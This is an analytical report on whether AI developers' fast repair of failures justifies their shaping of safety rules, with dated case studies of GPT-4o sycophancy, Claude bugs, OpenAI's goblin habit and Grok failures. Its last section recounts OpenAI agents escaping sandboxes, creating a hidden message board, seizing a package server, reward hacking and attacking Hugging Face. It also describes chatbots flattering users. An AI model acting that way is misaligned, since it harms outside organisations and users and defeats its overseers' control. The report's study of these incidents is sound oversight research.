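# Foresight or fast repair: what AI developers' experience with failures is worth for safety rules

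## What is being claimed about builders and their mistakes?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The builders are the few organisations that train and run them, while regulators, auditors, academics and users deal with the models from outside. Builders take an active part in the debate over what safety rules governments should impose on them. Some people in the industry think builders should play a large part, because rules cannot be credible without input from people who have trained frontier models.

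Critics reply that builders' models keep surprising them. If training a model does not let a company predict what the model will do, it is unclear what useful knowledge the company can offer a regulator. One answer is that builders are indeed surprised, but their experience is valuable for repairing failures. The people who train and run a system can find out what went wrong and patch or withdraw it, and they have sometimes done so within days.

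### The claim that rules need builders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an early and careful case for building in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its explanation of why the company exists. It argued that safety research has to happen on frontier systems because the most serious problems might arise only in models near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could show it. In a footnote, it added that access through an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a model, is not enough. It said that interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require a company to develop the systems itself.

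Anthropic called the space of possible failures "difficult to traverse from the armchair alone" and expected that methods for detecting and mitigating safety problems would need repeated trial and revision.

Anthropic made only a modest claim about how its research bears on rules. It wrote that its studies inform its policy work and that it aims to give policymakers insights and tools, but it did not write that builders should set the rules. Two months later, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, came much closer to saying that. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech*, reported that Schmidt thought nobody outside the industry knew enough to define reasonable boundaries for AI, and that he preferred an agreement among "the key players" to early regulation. His bluntest statement, also reported by Fortune (2023),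 was "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." By December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Schmidt was saying that government has a role and that technologists should not be the only ones deciding.

Anthropic still holds its version. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave. There it referred readers to the 2023 statement and wrote that commercial success lets it study frontier models and have more influence on policy and industry norms. Lawfare quoted the constitution as calling the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "Our theory of change remains the same today."

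The 2023 statement rests mostly on the knowledge a company can gain only by training large models. The 2026 texts rest at least as much on influence, arguing that other companies copy a leading firm's safety practices and that a successful firm has more say over policy. A company could have that influence without any special knowledge of how models fail, so critics who point to surprises challenge only the claim about knowledge.

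### The objection from surprise

The best evidence for the objection comes from builders. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it found it "very difficult" to predict how AI systems would behave even a short time ahead. In May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that "we can't predict every issue."

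The surprises have since grown more serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that use tools and take many steps toward a task with little human direction) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He said similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Testing before release offers limited reassurance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations at the time were extremely likely to overlook important threats or underestimate what a model could do.

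This hurts the claim less than it first appears to, because Anthropic offered unpredictability as a reason for building. If nobody can work out a model's faults by thinking about it, somebody has to train one and look. But no record could count against builders if their successful predictions are taken as evidence that they understand their models, and their failed ones as evidence that the world needs them to experiment. Anyone making the claim needs to name something that builders do in response to a surprise and that others cannot do.

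In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI accepted that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, and promised that "we'll keep moving quickly to fix issues and prevent harm". This is a claim about speed, so it can be checked against the dates when problems were found and fixed.

### The argument from repair

As a chain of premises, the reply goes like this:

1. Builders seldom foresee the specific failures of their models.
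2. Builders fix those failures within days.
3. Outsiders could not have done the same.
4. Good safety rules need the skill that such fixing takes.
5. Therefore builders must shape the rules.

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a sharp critic of Anthropic, accepts a good part of the factual picture. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that Amodei has to believe "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz granted that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems, but he rejects the bet that the same approach will be adequate on the way to superintelligence.

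Each premise needs a different kind of evidence, and readers will understand most of that evidence only if they know roughly how a model gets from training to public release.

### How a model reaches its users

Builders first train a base model on a very large body of text, then turn it into a usable assistant through post-training. OpenAI described two steps in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt several times, the company scores the responses, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. Training usually uses several kinds, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the finished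 model behaves. A change that looks harmless alone can therefore upset the balance when combined with others.

Before launch OpenAI ran four kinds of check, each of which is blind in its own way:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions, so they measure only what somebody thought to ask.
- In spot checks, experienced staff talk to the model at length. They may notice that something is off without being able to put a number on it.
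- Safety evaluations look mainly for direct harms by malicious users, and for dangerous capabilities in the strongest models. In spring 2025 a bad result in this area could block a launch, whereas OpenAI mostly used its tests for deception and for hallucination (confident falsehood) to track progress.
- A/B tests give the new version to a small number of real users and compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. A model that flatters people can do well here.

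The company then releases the model in steps, from the small test group to everyone, and watches for trouble. Staging helps only if someone measures the right thing at each step. After launch, the company has two quick remedies that require no new training. It can change the system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every conversation, or it can roll back to an earlier version of the model.

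This scheme works poorly for agents, because an agent with access to tools can do damage while its builder is still testing it, before any release that the builder could stage or reverse.

### Whether builders really fail to foresee

Testing the first premise would mean comparing what a builder wrote before release (test plans, risk assessments, internal warnings) with what went wrong afterwards. A list of incidents alone is not enough, and it is biased against the builders, because a fault that testers catch and engineers remove usually causes no incident.

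"Not foreseen" also covers three different situations. Sometimes nobody had imagined the failure. In 2023, Anthropic expected some failures of this kind, warning of problems that might appear only once AI systems are smart enough to understand their place in the world. Sometimes people knew about the type of failure, but the builder did not test for it. And sometimes a tester raised a concern about the specific model and the builder went ahead.

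The fault in the GPT-4o update was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and developers knew about this risk beforehand. Anthropic had named it in a 2023 list of faults that developers had already met. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company was researching related problems, but its launch process did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this vague warning against good test scores and favourable user ratings, launched the update, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

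These distinctions matter because different failures call for different remedies. If nobody could have imagined a failure, quick repair may be the best available response. If the builder knew of the fault but had no test for it, a rule requiring the test would have helped, and a regulator who had read the 2023 list could have proposed that rule. If the builder overruled its testers, the remedy is a rule about who may stop a launch, and neither this rule nor the testing rule calls for much skill in repair.

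### When the clock starts

The second premise, that builders fix failures within days, needs dates, and more of them than a company's announcement usually contains. An incident has five parts:

- onset, when the harmful behaviour begins;
- detection, when the builder recognises it as a failure;
- diagnosis, when the builder works out the cause;
- mitigation, when the builder stops the behaviour or greatly reduces it;
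- root-cause repair, when the builder removes whatever produced it, such as a faulty reward signal.

The time to detect a failure starts when the failure begins, and the time to mitigate it starts when it is detected. Diagnosis can come after mitigation, because a company can return to an older model without knowing what was wrong with the new one.

The measured response time can depend heavily on where the count starts and stops. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night. That first patch came less than a day after OpenAI recognized the problem, but the rollback finished about five days after the release began. There is no figure for the time from release to root-cause repair, because on the eighth day OpenAI was still working to understand fully what had happened. Starting the count on Thursday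 also favors OpenAI, since some users had already received the model in A/B tests.

So supporting the premise requires full timelines and a later check on whether the fault came back. It also requires some allowance for missing information. Failures that no one has noticed have no detection time, so they cannot raise a builder's average. Builders write most of the accounts, too. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026), who writes about technical documentation, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Dates that an outside party can confirm deserve more weight.

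### What outsiders lack

Outsiders cannot repair frontier models because they do not have access to them. The third premise has to mean more than this to support a special role for builders, and useful evidence would show whether outsiders also lack the skill.

Some of the builders' advantage comes from access. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, argued that frontier developers may be the people best able to identify a near-miss, in part because they can see how customers use their models. That is a good reason to listen to them, but a regulator would share this advantage if it could see the same records. Similarly, Anthropic's footnote about the limits of API access shows that outsiders need deeper access, but not that they need to be builders. Evaluators can sometimes get deeper access. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* mentions access to versions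 without safety training and permission to fine-tune a model, although both make it more important to guard the model against theft.

Amodei's own proposal of September 2026 gives a reason to doubt the premise. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. If these evaluators can trace a failure to its cause as well as the company's engineers can, then access was what outsiders lacked.

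### From repair to rules

Assessing the fourth premise requires looking at actual rules and asking which ones a person who had never repaired a model would get wrong. The best argument that such rules exist comes from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed legislation would probably have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

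This is a reasonable argument for basing rules on experience of failure, but a weaker one for relying on the people who had that experience, because others can use any knowledge that a company can disclose. Amodei's answer to the dilemma was to make companies disclose their tests and report serious incidents, so that legislators could use the evidence later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly expected companies' risk-management practices to appear early, in rough form, and improve with revision. It advised critics to look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions, which outsiders can check in published documents.

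Some rules do seem to need a repairer's knowledge, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a duty to keep an earlier model ready for use. But skill with rollbacks does not settle how much danger a company may impose on the public. Repair is also little help against an irreversible failure, one whose main harm remains after the builder has corrected or shut down the system. Anthropic wrote in Claude's constitution that humanity does "need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". Rules against such mistakes have to work before the failure happens, and people who argue for relying on builders' experience have already conceded that builders are poor at foreseeing failures.

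The conclusion is also ambiguous, because builders might "shape" rules by supplying evidence, by advising the people who write them, or by writing them. All four premises could be true and still establish only that legislators should get evidence and advice from builders. To show that builders should write the rules, the argument would also need the premise that they would use their skill for the public even where a good rule would cost them money. Settling that would take a record of what builders did when safety conflicted with revenue, including which rules they supported and which they opposed, rather than timelines of past repairs.

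## How fast were chatbot failures found and fixed, and did the fixes last?

The premise that developers fix failures within days is about half right. This section covers eleven faults with known dates in ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok. In most of them, the developer reversed a bad change within hours or days of identifying it as the cause. But finding the cause often took weeks, and users usually noticed the problem first. Several fixes also stopped a symptom but left in place something that caused trouble again later.

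### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had replaced its sycophantic GPT-4o update by 29 April 2025, five days after the release began. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it swapped models.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (details that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

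A made-up example shows how adding a second signal can reduce the first one's influence, even if the first is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the click signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the honest answer. If clicks supply 40 per cent of the total score, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training makes flattery more likely. With these numbers, this happens whenever clicks count for more than a third of the total. OpenAI did not give its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

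Earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained the error more simply, saying the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how somebody feels about one answer just after reading it, not whether the advice turned out well.

Beyond the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

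The withdrawn version did not come back, but chatbots still commonly flatter users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. Average sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The study's own baseline chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were more sycophantic than 64.8 per cent of the models in the comparison.

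*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) collects earlier findings that are consistent with this. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

None of these studies measured the April update, so they cannot show how much worse it was than the versions around it. They do suggest that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to an ordinary level of flattery and that the industry's chatbots have not become much less flattering since. How much harm that ordinary level does is a separate question. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that even chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices.

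Withdrawing a model is also harder if people like it. Test users had liked the April update, and OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. A developer can always switch a model off, but this gets harder once people depend on it, and they may well come to depend on a model that is too eager to please.

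### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic took much longer to resolve three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude, none of which involved the model's training. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the trouble began on 5 August, when its systems started wrongly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

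Users began to complain in early August, but so few requests were going to the wrong servers that the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached the wrong server once would probably reach it again with the next message. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

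Two more faults had appeared by then. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting that made some models drop Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or write obvious syntax errors in code. It identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September, eight days later. The other fault began on 25 or 26 August (the company's account gives both dates) and is the most instructive about whether fixes last.

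Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then drawing from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token when running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Engineers added a workaround and later found the cause. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so two steps that should have agreed on the top token sometimes disagreed, and the software dropped it.

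In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They believed they had solved the root cause, so they also removed the old workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Claude's software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Once the workaround was gone, those errors reached users.

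This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there. It then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient calculation, and worked on the underlying flaw with the developers of the chip's compiler, the software that translates code into the chip's instructions.

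Anthropic had full access to its own system and had correctly diagnosed the precision problem, but it wrongly believed it had found the root cause. This is a reason to treat any company's announcement of a root cause as provisional until the fix has held through a few later code changes.

For the routing error, Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after onset. The fix had reached the company's own platform and Google Cloud by 16 September and Amazon's Bedrock service by 18 September, 44 days after onset. Anthropic took most of the first month to recognise the problem and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations did not detect what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could look at. Such controls protect users, but they mean that developers do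 not automatically see everything their systems do.

### Claude Code, seven months later

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems and better tools for following up user complaints. The following spring offered an early test of those promises. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced another run of complaints to three changes:

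- On 4 March 2026 it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits were making the program look frozen. It went back to the old default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
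- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. It removed the line on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

The bugs of 2025 did not return, and these faults were in a different layer of the product, but detection seems to have been weak in much the same way. Anthropic again struggled to distinguish early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were running a different build from the public one. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and the company then needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible reports from users made the repairs possible.

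InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls without access to Anthropic's code. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims, but the symptoms she measured match the causes Anthropic identified.

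Anthropic removed the length limit as soon as the 3 per cent drop appeared, which shows how quickly a company can act once it has a good measurement. The lower reasoning default lasted 34 days because the obstacle was Anthropic's judgement. It had chosen the setting on purpose, and when users complained, it first tried to make the option to change the setting easier to see.

Not all customers were convinced that the repairs had worked. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and quoted one who said the tool had been barely usable in the days before the company's explanation. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user claimed that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after their announced removal. Checking this single report would require copies of the prompt from before and after 20 April.

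### The goblin habit

ChatGPT's overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" was close to harmless, but it is the best-documented example of a developer tracing bad behaviour to a reward signal. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not look alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue them for some months.

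Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again, this time finding a strong clue. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, and the one called "Nerdy", which was instructed to be playful with language, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

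Researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks without them. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers without them, which nobody had intended.

That explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the ones elsewhere. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. It attributed this to a feedback loop. The model was rewarded for playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so it wrote about goblins more often. Some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which spread the habit to conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

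OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes addressed the root cause, but they came too late for the next model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Goblins were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt to suppress them.

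OpenAI saw no urgency, so the roughly four months between November and March are weak evidence of how fast it could have worked. The overlap between models matters more. Developers train new models while they are still learning what is wrong with the current one, so a fault can pass into the successor before anyone understands it. Rolling back GPT-5.5 would not have helped, because its predecessor already had the habit. A more harmful habit could spread the same way, and if it were as subtle as this one was at first, it could last through a whole model generation before anyone made fixing it a priority.

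### Grok, three times

xAI's record allows a different check, because the company had three serious public failures with Grok in about eight months and described its remedies after each of the first two. If repair teaches a builder to avoid trouble, the later failures should have been rarer or milder.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a user had asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI reversed what it called an unauthorized modification. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes.

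The May failure was the second such episode that year. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in February xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism as sources of misinformation. xAI removed those instructions, but Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer, and one person could evidently still change the prompt alone. After the May failure, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop individual employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

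Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed out that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company also updated code that feeds into the bot. That update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the new line from the prompt on Tuesday, 8 July.

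xAI's own explanation was that the code update had brought back a set of old instructions. It said that it had deleted them and restructured the system, and it described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in words that Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* quotes. Musk's account was different. As Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. Both could be true, with the old instructions as the trigger and the model's training as the reason they had such an effect. In that case xAI had removed the trigger and still had the training to repair.

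The May reforms did some good in July, because xAI had published the prompt and outsiders could see at once that it had changed. But a rule against lone employees editing the prompt does not prevent a code update from reviving old instructions, or a company from approving a reckless one itself. The promised monitoring team either did not exist yet or did not stop the bot for most of a day, although the offensive posts may have started some time after the update.

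The failure of January 2026 came from Grok's photo editing feature, which people used to undress women and children in pictures and then post the results. Some had done so as early as May 2025, but by late December it was happening on a mass scale. On 3 January 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent work to fix them.

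This time xAI did not fix the problem quickly. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still let anyone make pictures, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and DW noted that these applied to paying users too.

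Outsiders tested the repair unusually soon. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that most of the Grok content it had analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That is weak evidence by itself, because Grok had a mode for adult content and the finding does not separate consensual images from abusive ones. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Nine reporters prompted Grok repeatedly after the new measures, and it sometimes produced sexualised images even when they had told it that the person in the picture did not consent. The measures did have some effect. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which covered the same test, noted that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in such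 large numbers.

In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the image tool had been released without proper safeguards and that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that xAI had accepted only some of the recommendations and that the violation was continuing. It also quoted a complaint that the safeguards should have been there "at the outset, not after the fact". The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that by October Ofcom, the British media regulator, was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It also mentioned new restrictions on Grok.

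xAI's patches worked on the faults they targeted in May and July, but they did not prevent the next failure. In xAI's defence, the three had different immediate causes, and no single patch would have covered them all. What they share is that a change or a feature reached the public before anyone had adequately checked what it would do, and patching the result each time left that practice alone. The January case also raises the question of will. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails were absent because the company had removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, xAI's skill at repair was never the main constraint.

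### Which failures get written up

Companies choose which failures to explain in public, so an average response time calculated from these episodes would mean very little. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but had done so because of the scope and complexity of the bugs. Users had already complained about all the OpenAI and Anthropic problems described here, and each company published its main account after it had a fix or at least a patch in place.

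The selection mostly leaves out faults that engineers fixed before any customer complained, which makes developers look slower than they are. It also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, or that a company has noticed but has not managed to fix, which makes developers look better than they are. No one outside the companies knows how large either group is.

A legal duty to report does not solve this if the company decides what the report covers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok as a risk, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The January 2026 failure lasted the longest of the three Grok cases, and it is the only one whose record comes mostly from regulators and reporters.

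In the table, "none reported" means only that no later account mentions a return.

| Episode | Onset | Who noticed first | Recognition | Mitigation | Root cause found | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers, vaguely, before launch | 27 April | Prompt patch 27 April; rollback 28–29 April | Early assessment by 2 May: combined changes weakened the main reward signal | That version did not return; milder sycophancy persists across models |
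| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025 | Users | Investigation from late August | Fix from 4 September, complete by 18 September | Requests sent to the wrong servers | None reported |
| Claude corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Users | By 2 September | 2 September | Wrong server setting | None reported |
| Claude token-selection bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; users for Opus 3 | By 4 September | Rollbacks 4 and 12 September | Approximate top-k, by 17 September | Surfaced when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 |
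| Claude Code reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | Users | By 7 April | 7 April | Deliberate trade-off | None reported |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users | By 10 April | 10 April | Clearing bug, after more than a week's search | None reported |
| Claude Code length limit | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | By 20 April | 20 April | One line in the system prompt | One user disputed the removal |
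| Goblin habit | GPT-5.1 or earlier | Users and a safety researcher | November 2025 | Nerdy personality retired March 2026; prompt patch for GPT-5.5 | Nerdy reward signal, after GPT-5.4 | Returned in GPT-5.5 |
| Grok "white genocide" replies | 14 May 2025 | Users on X | By 15 May | Within hours | Unauthorized prompt change | Followed a similar prompt change in February |
| Grok antisemitic posts | 7–8 July 2025 | Unclear; the posts were public | 8 July | Bot disabled after 16 hours | Old instructions, according to xAI; Musk also blamed the model | None reported |
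| Grok sexualised images | Mass use from late December 2025 | Users and reporters | By 3 January 2026 | Partial limits 9 and 14 January | Launch without proper safeguards, according to Canada's regulator | Continued after the limits |

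## Were agent break-ins caught as quickly?

No, when agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026, developers usually took weeks or months to recognise it, although OpenAI acted within hours once an alert made its staff look closely. Chatbot users could see bad answers and complain about them. When an agent goes wrong during training or testing, nobody may be reading its output, and the organisation it breaks into may not know whose agent it was.

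Quick repair also helps less with agent break-ins. A faulty chatbot keeps giving bad answers until somebody fixes it, so fixing it a day sooner protects some users. An agent may finish a break-in within hours, and a developer that finds out later can protect only the next target. For break-ins, the time to detect a failure therefore matters more than the time to mitigate it.

### From a note in May to an outage in July

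The best-documented case is the one Amodei described in September, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates come from a technical report by OpenAI, which has a timeline accurate to the minute, and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. OpenAI therefore wrote most of the record of its own failure, but the security firm CrowdStrike checked the key findings, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved.

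The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. In many of these training runs, OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or any way to communicate with one another.

On 12 May 2026, an agent could not find a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block internet access. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both message-board activity and forbidden access.

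The activity continued for another month. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also worked out that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

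That advice probably seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to attempt some hacking, so staff who see suspicious traffic from the test may conclude that it is working. Still, the responders had the facts they needed two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and drew the wrong conclusion. The 27 June alert appears in OpenAI's technical report but not in the 16-entry timeline in its shorter account, so anyone relying on the shorter account would undercount the missed chances by one.

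### What the first repair removed

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after responders found that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after the incident was opened. OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to Artifactory's maker on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

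By the standard of the chatbot cases, this repair was fast and competent. But less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were back on the internet, and later on 8 July they set up a new message board.

The responders had treated the problem as a compromised server. Rebuilding it wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response did not know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Yet the team that noticed the activity in May had seen part of this, and so had the responders of 27 June. The company had the knowledge it needed, but the people who decided when to restart had not received it.

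OpenAI's later investigation identified four patterns behind the attack, none of which a new server could remove:

- reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating;
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorised communication;
- a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

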